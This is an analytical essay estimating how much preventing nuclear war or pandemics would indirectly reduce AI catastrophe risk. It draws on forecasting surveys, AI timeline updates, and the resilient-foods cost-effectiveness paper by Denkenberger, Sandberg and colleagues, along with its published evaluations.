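No past shock has destroyed the industry of the leading technological power. The Manhattan Project spent about two-thirds of its money on construction, in a country that was not being bombed. A nuclear war that wrecked American cities would take away the builders, power stations and factories that such a project needs. The countries damaged in the 1940s also recovered while the world's largest economy was intact and could help them. poppinfresh notes that the world wars barely show on a graph of world population, but a country can regain its population long before it can make advanced chips.

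The Americans also had several ways to produce material for a bomb, and low-grade uranium ore is so common that nobody could have controlled it for long. AI depends on a much narrower supply. Companies in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch manufacturer. The nearest wartime parallel is Germany's supply of heavy water, which its reactor research needed because German scientists had wrongly ruled out graphite. The heavy water came from one plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged repeatedly. Losing a few chip factories could slow AI far more than the Second World War slowed nuclear physics, although developers would still have the chips they had already bought.

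COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the world's population, so it was mild compared with the pandemics that worry people most. In the 2008 survey that Tomasik used, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than a billion people, which is at least one in eight people today. The experience of 2020 is fairly strong evidence that a pandemic like COVID-19 would not delay AI, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a pandemic that left power stations and chip factories without workers.

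AI also differs from the bomb. Ord warns that companies may lead its development, that it is not simply a weapon, and that the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote. After a nuclear war, the last of these differences would largely disappear, and governments might take over the companies. So if at least two hostile powers still have working AI industries, the Second World War is a better guide to AI after a nuclear war than to AI in peacetime, and it supports Tomasik moderately well. If every leading power has lost its AI industry, the fate of the German and Japanese programmes gives some support to the delay argument, but the speed of the Soviet recovery is a reason to doubt that the delay would last.

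A war over Taiwan would fit neither pattern, because it could slow AI down while making the United States and China more hostile to each other. It could cut off the supply of new chips but leave most American and Chinese data centres standing.

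## How large the benefit would be

History can at best show the direction of a catastrophe's effect, so the numbers in the formula have to come from forecasts and guesses. Several surveys provide evidence about p, the probability of a catastrophe within the window, and one also gives some idea of r, the fraction of p that a grant could remove. For s, the shift in AI risk, there are only guesses about broader questions.

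### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe

Between March and May 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people before 2045. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of this survey, the largest of its kind. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public gave a median of 10%.

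Spread evenly over the 21 years or so to 2045, these answers imply the following yearly risks, which give a value of p for any window:

| Who answered | Risk per year | p over 2 years | p over 10 years | p over 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Nuclear experts | 0.25% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| US public | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 11.3% |

Superforecasters have the best record, but mostly on questions that resolve within one to six months. Nobody knows whether their skill extends to twenty years. In a 2022 tournament, which Williams and colleagues also cite, superforecasters gave a yearly chance of 0.05% to 0.06% that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity. That is about 800 million people, 80 times the later survey's threshold of 10 million, yet the yearly rates are almost the same. A war that kills 10 million people should be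 much more likely than one that kills 800 million. The two panels may simply have differed, but at least one of the medians is probably far from the true risk.

Experts have given much higher probabilities for smaller events. In 2005, 79 specialists in security and non-proliferation gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack of any kind within ten years. No attack happened, but that was the more likely outcome even if the estimate was right.

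In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen since he finished his book. He cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the expiry, due in February 2026, of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia. He did not offer a new probability.

The experts in the 2024 survey thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over that and four other conflicts: China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Only some of these wars would devastate a country that leads in AI. Suppose each accounts for a fifth of p, and that either of the first two, which would involve the United States, would shift AI risk by 5 points, while the other three would not change it. The average s is then 2 points, so a funder who multiplies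 all of p by 5 points will overstate the benefit.

### How AI progress could raise the chance of war

Spreading a forecast evenly over two decades gives each year about the same risk. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2024 that the years of rapid AI progress could be far more dangerous than the years before them, because AI that automates research would also speed up military technology.

He started from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon had studied. War is destructive, so some bargain should nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. One reason states fight anyway is that they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain. Nuclear peace now depends on the threat of retaliation. A state that pulled far ahead in AI might become able to disarm or control its rivals without fear of retaliation. It could promise not to, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it had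 that power. A rival that foresaw this might decide to strike while it still could. The same logic applies if a new technology might make a disarming first strike possible, because rivals would be tempted to act before it arrived.

States also fight when they misjudge each other's strength. Fast progress gives each side more to hide, and a government with a secret advantage may be unable to demonstrate it without helping its rivals copy it. Leaders would have to interpret all this under stress and without precedents, so they could start a war against their own interests even if a peaceful outcome was available. Cotton-Barratt feared that a frightening period of change would also inflame national pride, which makes some reasonable compromises unacceptable.

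As a crude starting point, he supposed that rapid AI progress was as likely to divide the yearly risk by ten as to multiply it by ten. This assumption raises the average risk, because a yearly risk of 0.5% would become either 0.05% or 5%, which averages about 2.5%. Over two such years p is 4.9%, the same as over ten ordinary ones. A war is therefore not necessarily much less likely in a short window, even though there is less time for one.

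AI might also help governments negotiate or verify agreements. Cotton-Barratt expected the danger to rise before such tools were good enough and trusted enough to help, but he had little confidence in any particular estimate.

A foundation that raises its estimate of p because of Cotton-Barratt's argument should probably also lower its estimate of r for the hotline. A call between leaders can clear up a false alarm, but it helps much less when a government has correctly concluded that it will soon be unable to defend itself. Cotton-Barratt's own suggestions were better analysis for decision-makers and early agreements on sharing the power that AI brings.

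### How long the window lasts

Forecasts of AI progress made in 2026 differ by decades. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives its authors' median dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

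In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a much later date for AGI. It used a demanding definition of AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

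The earlier dates have since moved closer. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by 2035. The bigger change came in November, after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at only 50%.

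Other writers doubted it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued from internal OpenAI and Google figures that AI could complete only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Naam also argued that the gap between OpenAI's figures and the forecasts had widened between June and October.

None of these dates marks the end of the window. An automated coder could arrive years before anyone knows who will control advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone could come too late, because a company or government might settle that question with a system it never sold. It could also come too early, if people were still struggling for control long after AI could do most jobs. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator thezvi wrote about the end of the window more directly, and thought it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity would pass a point of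 no return during 2027.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments slow it down, the window lengthens and p rises, even if the slowdown makes AI safer.

### How much a war would change AI risk

The best-known number in this area is Ord's guess that a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear without great-power war. He put the total risk at one in six, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points. That figure already accounts for the chance that no such war happens, so it is comparable to p × s, not s alone. Dividing it by the probability of war gives a rough value for s, the harm done by each war.

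poppinfresh, the forum name of Stephen Clare, provides such a probability. Clare, who did most of this research at Founders Pledge, put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers before 2100 at about 35%. Dividing 1.7 by 0.35 gives almost 5 points of existential risk per war, from all dangers together. AI makes up about 60% of Ord's total. If war worsened every danger in proportion, AI's share would be a little under 3 points.

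This estimate is probably too high, even if both men guessed well. Ord's thought experiment removes the threat of war as well as war itself, and he believed that the threat had caused most of the existential risk of the twentieth century. Frightened states build dangerous things whether or not they fight, so some of the 1.7 points comes from decades of tension, which a hotline would not remove. Ord also never claimed that war affects AI risk in the same proportion as other risks.

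Clare also modelled the harm. He put the risk that a great-power war brings about an existential disaster this century at 1% to 2%, with more than 99% of it coming from future weapons. The model follows these weapons through three steps:

1. Somebody invents them, which Clare considered more likely than not.
2. Somebody uses them. He gave this a 5% to 30% chance without a great-power war and 30% to 70% with one.
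3. Their use causes an existential catastrophe. Here his ranges were 0.1% to 15% without a war and 0.5% to 25% with one.

The midpoints of these ranges imply that a war adds between 2.5 and 5 percentage points of existential risk, depending on how likely the first step is. Because the ranges are so wide, their midpoints may well be too high. More importantly, the result covers every kind of new weapon. Military AI is one of several candidates, and Clare left its share of the risk for further research.

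He did estimate the probability of one mechanism behind the indirect benefit, permanent rule by the victor of a war. He gave a 1% chance that a totalitarian state would take over the world after a great-power war, and a 1% chance that its rule would then be unbreakable everywhere and forever. The combined chance is one in 10,000, so lock-in would add 0.01 points to s. The figure could be larger if, as MacAskill worries, a dictatorship led the development of AGI, because a dictatorship with AGI might not need to conquer the world in the war itself.

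Clare left international tension out of the model because he was too uncertain about its effects, but Tomasik's argument depends on hostility and haste. So the 1% to 2% figure omits much of what belongs in s, and also includes a great deal that doesn't. Several academics Clare interviewed disliked the model, partly because it lacked feedback between new weapons and worsening relations. He expected more research to change some of its inputs by a factor of ten.

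Clare remarked that his total fitted Ord's guess nicely. The agreement is weak evidence, because Clare already knew Ord's work and both relied largely on judgment. Both also estimated the harm from war through all dangers combined, not through AI alone. Their totals are roughly 5 points, which suggests that 5 points is, if anything, a generous value for s.

### How much a grant could prevent

The 2024 nuclear survey is especially useful for estimating r because one of the policies it covered resembles the foundation's hotline. Between June and August of that year, Williams and colleagues asked about a secure communications network linking the leaders of every nuclear-armed state. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster 15%. Williams and colleagues told respondents to count only the effects of the network itself. A world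 in which rivals agree to build one is probably safer already, and the formula should not include that extra safety in the grant's benefit.

A grant, however, can only make governments more likely to build the network. The experts gave a 15% chance that governments would act on the idea within three years, and 25% if a non-profit team had $500 million to promote it. The money adds 10 percentage points to the chance of getting a 25% reduction, which makes r about 2.5%. The superforecasters gave 10% and 18%, which makes r about 1.2%. Multiplying medians is rough, but it shows that r can be much smaller than the effect of the policy. Even an r of 1% is a lot to expect from an ordinary grant.

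The network also takes time to set up. If governments decided to build it in the third year, it would come too late to help in a two-year window.

According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a notice for a seminar on what appears to be the same survey, respondents considered a no-first-use policy and limits on the US president's sole authority to launch relatively less important. The median expert thought the risk would halve if governments adopted all six of the survey's general policies, including the network, so 50% is a useful ceiling for r.

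### A worked example

The following estimate is illustrative. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 0.5% a year and that one would add 5 points to AI risk. The yearly figure matches the public's answer in the survey, so it is twice the experts' figure and ten times the superforecasters'. Over n years,

p = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

Multiplying p by s gives the amount that nuclear war contributes to AI risk:

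| Window | p | Contribution to AI risk, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.0% | 0.05 |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 0.24 |
| 24 years | 11.3% | 0.57 |

The experts' median date for AGI is 2050, 24 years after 2026, while the AI Futures Project's view is closer to two years. If total AI risk is 10%, preventing all nuclear catastrophes for ten years would remove about a fortieth of that risk.

A real grant does much less. Removing 1% of p over ten years lowers AI risk by 0.01 × 4.9% × 5, or about 0.0024 points. Put another way, the grant has roughly a one in 41,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Changing one input at a time gives:

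| Change to the ten-year example | Indirect benefit, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0024 |
| Window of 2 years | 0.0005 |
| Window of 24 years | 0.0057 |
| Yearly risk of 0.25% (experts) | 0.0012 |
| Yearly risk of 0.05% (superforecasters) | 0.00025 |
| s of 10 points | 0.0049 |
| s of 1 point | 0.0005 |
| s of −5 points | −0.0024 |
| r of 2.5% | 0.0061 |
| r of 0.1% | 0.00024 |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving r or s halves the answer, and halving the yearly risk nearly does. The inputs that matter most are therefore those whose estimates could be furthest from the true value. The lowest and highest survey estimates of yearly risk differ by a factor of ten, and the choice of window changes the answer by a factor of about eleven. A funder can narrow the range for r by studying the particular grant. But s could be 5, 0.01 if lock-in is the only mechanism that works, or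 negative, and no survey has narrowed that range. Better forecasts of nuclear war would help a funder little without knowing whether s is positive.

Errors in the inputs can also compound. With the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, a two-year window, an s of 1 point and an r of 1%, the benefit is 0.00001 points. With a 0.5% yearly risk, a 24-year window, an s of 10 points and an r of 2.5%, the benefit is about 0.028 points, almost 3,000 times as much.

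A funder who is unsure about the window should average p over the possibilities instead of picking the most likely one. If the two-year window has a 40% chance and the other two have 30% each, the average p is 5.3%, and about two-thirds of that comes from the 24-year window, even though it is not the most likely. Most of the expected benefit of preventing nuclear war therefore comes from cases where AI arrives late, unless Cotton-Barratt is right that the last years before it arrives are exceptionally dangerous.

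The terms also depend on each other. If AI is two years away, a nuclear war might do little harm by damaging institutions, which had no time to act anyway, but it could do a lot of harm by making a government rush. If the window is 24 years, hostility from an early war might have time to fade. A more careful estimate would use a separate s for each year of the window.

### The pandemic version

Forecasts of pandemics often concern much smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) summarises answers from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% for 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts at solving problems in virology experiments. Most respondents expected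 AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests by the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that an OpenAI model had already reached it by April 2025.

A laboratory trial then gave some reason to think the danger was smaller. The non-profit Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About 5% of those with mid-2025 chatbots completed the three core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts before the results came out and 65 of them again afterwards. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the forecasts made before the results ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Respondents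 also said their median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Stronger models have come out since the trial, so its result may not hold for them.

A catastrophe, in the sense used here, requires many millions of deaths, so an outbreak that kills 100,000 people does not count. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI help could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, and that this would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. That is about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic on average, which is below that threshold, and most epidemics would kill fewer because a few enormous ones raise the average.

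Natural pandemics are more frequent. The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 each killed tens of millions, which suggests a risk of about 2% a year for a pandemic of that size. (COVID-19 may not belong in the natural category. Ord described credible investigations as evenly divided over whether it escaped from a laboratory.)

Estimates differ on whether nuclear or pandemic risk is greater. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought biological risks less likely than nuclear ones to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Ord, however, puts the existential risk from engineered and natural pandemics at about one in 30, and from nuclear war at one in 1,000. A funder interested in the indirect benefit needs the probability of survivable disasters, and Ord's figures provide little information about that.

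The next table is also illustrative. It assumes that one in ten human-caused epidemics above the 100,000 threshold kills many millions. For those, it uses an s of 5 points, the value for a case in which two AI powers blame each other. For a pandemic like COVID-19, which did not visibly slow AI and only slightly worsened relations between the United States and China, it uses 0.1 points. Every row uses a ten-year window and an r of 1%.

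| Pandemic | Yearly risk | p | s, in points | Indirect benefit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to COVID-19 | 2% | 18.3% | 0.1 | 0.00018 |
| Human-caused, many millions dead | 0.03% | 0.3% | 5 | 0.00015 |
| The same, five times likelier because of AI | 0.15% | 1.5% | 5 | 0.00075 |

All three figures are well below the 0.0024 points in the nuclear example, but the comparison is sensitive to the assumptions. If a pandemic like COVID-19 added 1 point to AI risk instead of 0.1, the first figure would rise to 0.0018. If governments quickly found a terrorist group responsible for the engineered pandemic, the other two figures would be smaller. The last figure also leaves out the direct benefit of stopping somebody from using AI to build a pathogen.

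The wastewater group would have to estimate r itself. Its best argument is that sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal an unfamiliar pathogen by its exponential growth, possibly before doctors notice any symptoms. How much of p this removes depends on how fast health agencies act on the warning. COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent, since governments knew about the virus for weeks before most of them acted.

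## What the published cost-effectiveness comparisons show

No survey has narrowed the range for s, but *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares preparing for a nuclear war with AI safety work and concludes that preparing is probably more cost-effective. It considers what donors would achieve by spending about $100 million on resilient foods such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The money would pay for research, pilot projects and planning, so that governments could expand production quickly after smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The paper cites an estimate that if the sun stayed blocked for five years and people had only today's food stores, about 90% of those who survived the war itself would die.

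Nobody can put a figure on the value of the whole future, so the researchers expressed every gain and loss as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential. They built two versions of their model with the same structure but different inputs. The survey model combines David Denkenberger's estimates with answers from a survey of researchers, and the Sandberg model uses the estimates of one co-author, Anders Sandberg. They ran each version 32,000 times, each time picking a random value for every uncertain input from its range.

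### What the food money would save

These are the average inputs on the food side:

| Input | Survey model | Sandberg model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of a full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the money would avert | 30% | 20% |
| Chance per year of a sudden 10% fall in world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
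| Long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the money would avert | 30% | 30% |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |

The survey model takes its estimate of war risk from an earlier analysis of how one side might mistake a false alarm for an attack. Denkenberger and colleagues lowered that estimate because no such war had happened in 47 years, and they left out deliberate attacks and wars involving China. The result is still more than twice the nuclear experts' figure from the 2024 survey, even though that figure also counted smaller wars.

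The 42% figure has weaker support. It comes from a survey that the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the resilient foods organisation for which Grilo worked, sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Eight replied, of whom two co-wrote the paper and four had ties to ALLFED. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged that this probably made the losses look larger and the food programme look more useful. They also cited a 30% estimate from 80,000 Hours, which is closer to the survey's figure than to Sandberg's.

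The two models differ far more on the smaller shortfalls, which might follow a regional nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption. The survey's figure for the damage to humanity's long-term potential is more than 400 times Sandberg's. In the survey model, preparing for these shortfalls does about as much for the distant future as preparing for a full-scale war, while in Sandberg's it does about a hundredth as much.

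### What the AI money would save

Both models use the same AI calculation, adapted from earlier work by Cotton-Barratt and others. It starts with AI risk, which Denkenberger and colleagues estimated in two ways. They put total existential risk over the next century at 16% and AI's share of it at 26%, which gives about 4.2%. They also estimated AI risk directly, at 8%. The first method gets two-thirds of the weight, so these averages imply an AI risk of about 5.4%.

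They next estimated the effect of adding one safety researcher. They expected about 500 people to be working on AI safety by the time anyone built dangerous systems, and guessed that doubling safety work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Spread over 500 extra researchers, that is 0.006% each. They multiplied this by 1.4, because the first extra researchers would achieve more than the last, and by 2.3, because somebody who joins the field now tends to draw in others. Each new researcher then averts about 0.019% of the bad outcomes. If AI risk is 5.4%, each researcher lowers it by about 0.001 percentage points, over a career that costs $6 million.

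Five hundred such careers cost $3 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that AI safety would receive this much anyway, and compared resilient foods with the next dollar spent on AI safety after that. The guess of 3% matters most here, and they were very unsure of it, giving a range from 0.1% to 10%.

### The results

Each ratio below is the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods divided by that of AI safety. The confidence is the share of the 32,000 runs in which resilient foods were more cost-effective.

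| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey model: ratio | Survey model: confidence | Sandberg model: ratio | Sandberg model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 or 4 | 93% |

The preprint gives the last Sandberg ratio as 3 in the text and 4 in the table. Its abstract also gives older confidence figures for the 100 millionth dollar, 86% and 95%. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022) gives 84% and 93%, which match the table.

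A confidence of 84% means that resilient foods were the better buy in 84% of the model's runs. This is the chance that they are actually the better buy only if the input ranges and the model's structure are right. Denkenberger and colleagues warned that both could be badly wrong, which greatly reduced their overall confidence.

They trusted the confidence figures more than the ratios, and a calculation by hand suggests why. Over 20 years, the survey model's war risk adds up to about 11%. Multiplying that by 42% and then by 30% gives 1.4% of humanity's long-term potential saved for $80 million. Using the averages above, spending the same amount on AI safety would save about 0.014%. Resilient foods would therefore save 100 times as much, even without counting any benefit from the smaller shortfalls, yet the table's ratio for average spending is only 20.

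One likely reason is that the range for the number of AI safety researchers is so wide that a few runs have almost none. In those runs, one extra researcher looks enormously productive, which raises the average for AI safety without making it come out ahead much more often. The ratio therefore depends heavily on a few extreme cases.

### How easily the result changes

Denkenberger and colleagues called their conclusion robust. In the survey model they had to set three inputs to pessimistic values at the same time before AI safety came out ahead, and in Sandberg's they had to change five. But they ran this test on the next dollar now, for which resilient foods lead by a factor of 400 or 100. For the 100 millionth dollar the lead is much smaller, and a single change can remove it:

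| Change to the comparison for the 100 millionth dollar | Survey model | Sandberg model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 |
| AI risk is 10% instead of 5.4% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Doubling safety work averts 10% of bad outcomes instead of 3% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Food preparations stay useful for 10 years | 3 | 0.4 |
| AI safety receives $6 billion instead of $3 billion | 12 | 6 |
| Sandberg's figures for the harm replace the survey's | 0.5 | 3 |

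These rough calculations change one input and scale the published ratio. The last row assumes that a full-scale war and the smaller shortfalls each account for half the benefit in the survey model. It shows how much that model's result depends on eight people's answers about the distant future.

The fourth row matters most to anyone who expects advanced AI soon. Denkenberger and colleagues noted that food preparations would lose their value once AGI arrived, because AGI would either destroy humanity or give it far better ways to survive a failed harvest. The preparations therefore cannot stay useful for much longer than the window, and if AGI arrives in two years, the ratios fall to about 0.6 and 0.08. A short window would also change the AI side of the comparison, since the calculation includes the cost of a researcher's entire career.

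The fifth row favours resilient foods because of diminishing returns to AI safety money.

### What the evaluators objected to

The Unjournal, which publishes experts' evaluations of research, chose *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for its first evaluation. Three experts gave the paper overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Anca Hanea, a specialist in modelling uncertainty who gave the 80, found the methods well documented but asked whether a hidden factor might affect both nuclear risk and AI. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who gave the 65, disclosed a friendship with Sandberg and did not feel qualified to judge the modelling, but worried that policymakers would mistake the 84% for the result of an experiment.

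The lowest rating came from Alex Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods"*. Bates thought the paper made a good case for treating fragile food supplies as a source of existential risk, but that its numbers deserved much less confidence. One of Bates's objections was that about $86 million of research seemed unlikely to remove so much of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The estimate seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying raw materials, and to assume that food distribution would survive the war.

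Bates also thought the model should have compared resilient foods with doing nothing, because comparing them only with AI safety makes a mediocre food programme look excellent if the AI estimate is poor. If both kinds of spending did harm, the model could still rank the less harmful one higher. Leaving AI out would also have removed the need to treat nuclear war and AI as unrelated.

The agreement between the two models did little to reassure Bates. The Sandberg model was in effect a survey with one respondent, who was also an author, and Bates suspected that Sandberg had seen the other results first. Another objection was that the paper applied no discount rate, so it counted costs and benefits in the distant future as fully as those today.

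Bates saw another problem in the case of the smaller shortfalls. If poor people could afford resilient foods when they couldn't afford ordinary food, companies could expect large profits from developing them and might do so without donations.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) replied in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* that Sandberg had not seen the inputs to the survey model. They agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. Doubling the cost would roughly halve the ratios. They called discounting a good subject for future work and pointed out that their estimate of the risk of nuclear war left out several ways one could start. They said they chose AI safety for comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and that they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety.

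That reply makes the paper less useful as a guide for a funder with a fixed budget, who has to take the money from other work. But the case for an initial grant is stronger than the case for the whole $100 million. A 400-fold or 100-fold lead leaves much more room for error, and a small first project could test the cost estimate that Bates doubted.

### The companion paper on losing electricity

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues also applied their method to disasters that shut down electricity and industry, in a companion paper published in 2021. The draft, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, covers solar storms, cyberattacks, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and pandemics so severe that too few people would go to work. They proposed spending about $30 million on a network of backup radios, instructions for farming and making tools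 without industry, and plans for moving people to food and water.

Again there were two models. One used a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and it found the 30 millionth dollar to be 20 times as cost-effective as AI safety, with 88% confidence. The other used Sandberg's estimates, and it found the last dollar of the programme to be only 0.05 times as cost-effective on average, although still more cost-effective than AI safety in about half the runs. The average for AI safety again depends heavily on a small chance of very high returns. The two models differ by a factor of 400 on the same proposal, so the result depends more on who supplies the estimates than on the researchers' calculations.

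The draft is more useful for its discussion of value lock-in. Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that losing industry would delay AGI, so the worse values of a damaged society might fade before AGI could make them permanent. This version of the delay argument suggests that a catastrophe that destroys industry everywhere might do less harm through lock-in than one that leaves AI companies running in a world where people are angrier.

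### The missing estimate for AI

Neither paper measures the indirect benefit. Respondents to the resilient foods survey gave a single percentage for everything a full-scale nuclear war might do to humanity's potential. The question mentioned extinction, the permanent loss of cities or industry, values that make later catastrophes more likely, and worse values in AGI. The answers don't show how much of the 42% or the 7% respondents attributed to AI.

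The totals give a rough sense of how large s could be. If Sandberg is right that a war would reduce humanity's potential by 7% through all routes combined, an s of 5 points would account for most of that loss. It would account for about an eighth of the survey's figure. But the totals aren't strict limits on s, because respondents may have subtracted the benefits of a delay, and because a loss of potential is not quite the same as a probability of catastrophe.

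Denkenberger and colleagues kept AI risk the same whether or not a nuclear war happened, which amounts to setting s at zero. They knew this was unrealistic. They wrote that a war before AGI could lead to a collapse that prevented anyone from ever building it, and that the effect on AI's impact could be good or bad. In their reply to the Unjournal evaluators, they added that a better model would have to account for how many chip factories a war would destroy, whether governments would feel more pressure to use autonomous systems afterwards, and how the data for training AI would differ. They thought addressing these questions properly was beyond the scope of the paper.

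A new survey could at least separate the AI route from the others by having each respondent estimate AI risk with and without a war, and then after a war if governments had already prepared resilient foods. No published model appears to separate the routes this way. Clare's estimate for permanent totalitarian rule comes closest, but it covers conquest and not what a damaged society would do with AGI.

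### Preventing a catastrophe and preparing for one

The foundation could not work out what its hotline was worth from even a perfect estimate for resilient foods. The hotline reduces p, while resilient foods help after a war has started and can then lower AI risk only by reducing s.

Tomasik usually gave credit only for prevention, because recovery measures do not avert the disorder and hostility he feared. People who survive a nuclear war by eating mushrooms and seaweed may hate the enemy just as much. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he also argued that survivors might go on to cause suffering on a cosmic scale, a reason most people would reject. Someone who rejects it still has to explain how feeding people would make AI developers more careful.

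Tomasik added that recovery plans might make disasters more likely by making them less frightening. Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate this effect from the Cold War. After scientists predicted nuclear winter, the expected death toll of a nuclear war rose about tenfold, and arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended. The researchers put the reduction in potential damage at about 10%, because the warheads removed would have hit the least populated targets. They concluded that leaders respond only slightly to the harm they expect outside the target countries, and that a food plan would lose about 1% of its benefit. The survey model uses 4% to be cautious, and Sandberg used 0.4%. The estimate depends on a single historical episode, when the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

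Resilient foods are most likely to protect the AI transition in a smaller disaster. Suppose a war between India and Pakistan cuts world harvests by a tenth. AI companies in the United States and China keep working, while food prices rise beyond the reach of poor people and governments begin to ban exports. Denkenberger and colleagues thought such a shortage could cause enough instability to start a full-scale nuclear war. If extra food prevented that war, the foundation could count the preparation as a reduction in p. It would also fit Tomasik's exception for measures that keep society stable.

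The effect of a food programme on AI is harder to predict after a full-scale nuclear war. Extra food would give governments less reason to fight and less reason to rely on untested AI to manage a famine. But it would also feed engineers and chip workers, so if hunger would otherwise have stopped AI development in the surviving countries, development would resume sooner, possibly while those countries were still hostile to each other. Someone persuaded by the delay argument would count that as a drawback, though hardly as a reason to let people starve.

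The foundation can still work out how much resilient foods would have to reduce s, the harm a war would do to the AI transition, to compete with direct AI work. By the averages in the 2022 paper, $100 million spent on AI safety lowers AI risk by about 0.018 points. At 0.6% a year, the chance of a full-scale war over ten years is about 6%. A food programme of the same cost would therefore match the AI work if it reduced s by 0.3 points, for example from 5 to 4.7. If AI research is ten times as productive as those averages suggest, the food programme would have to reduce s by 3 points, which is more than half of s if it starts at 5.

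## How funders and researchers have used or rejected the argument

Several funders pay for the kinds of projects the argument recommends, but they mostly give other reasons. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, comes closest to using the argument. 80,000 Hours accepts much of the reasoning but still advises most people to work directly on AI or another specific danger.

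### Founders Pledge and great-power tension

In Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, which he finished in August 2021, Clare described five ways that tension between great powers could lead to an existential catastrophe:

1. States fail to cooperate against some other danger.
2. A new technology causes a disaster.
3. States fight a nuclear war.
4. A totalitarian state makes its rule permanent.
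5. A war weakens humanity, and a later disaster finishes it off.

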